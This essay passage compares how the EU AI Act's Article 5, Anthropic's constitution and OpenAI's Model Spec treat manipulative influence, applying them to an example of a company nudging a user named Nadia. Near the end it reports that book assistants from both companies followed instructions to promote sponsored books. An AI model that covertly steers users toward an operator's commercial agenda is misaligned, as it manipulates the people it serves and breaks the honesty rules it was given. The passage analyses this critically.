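Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

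The phrase about a decision she would not otherwise have taken is close to the third premise of the operator argument, but the law also requires impaired judgement and harm. Neither prohibition mentions how accurately the company could foresee her response. The message about Nadia's father might well fall outside both, because bereavement isn't clearly on the list of vulnerabilities and £90 is probably not significant harm. The same article does forbid predicting a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling, but not because someone might use the prediction to induce the crime.

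AI developers' rules are broader in some respects. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also lists two warning signs: the model would not be comfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence her, or it would expect her to be upset on finding out. This version of the disclosure rule tests whether she would object, rather than whether she would still comply. It handles the message about Nadia's father better than a count of sales would, because Nadia could be appalled by the method and still keep the plan.

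OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. On politics, the 2025 version allows persuasive writing for a particular demographic group but not content that exploits an individual's or a group's characteristics for manipulative purposes. This comes closest to a rule about user models, but it restricts only what a model does with its knowledge of a person, so a company could know exactly what someone would say to every appeal without breaking it.

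AI systems do not always follow published rules. The book assistants, which included models from both companies, followed instructions to promote the sponsored books. Neither the EU law nor either company's document would treat Nadia's progress message differently if its forecast were 99% instead of 70%. Someone who shares Zimmerman's view of complete control might reasonably want them to treat it differently, at least if the company had an equally reliable message for everything else it wanted from her.
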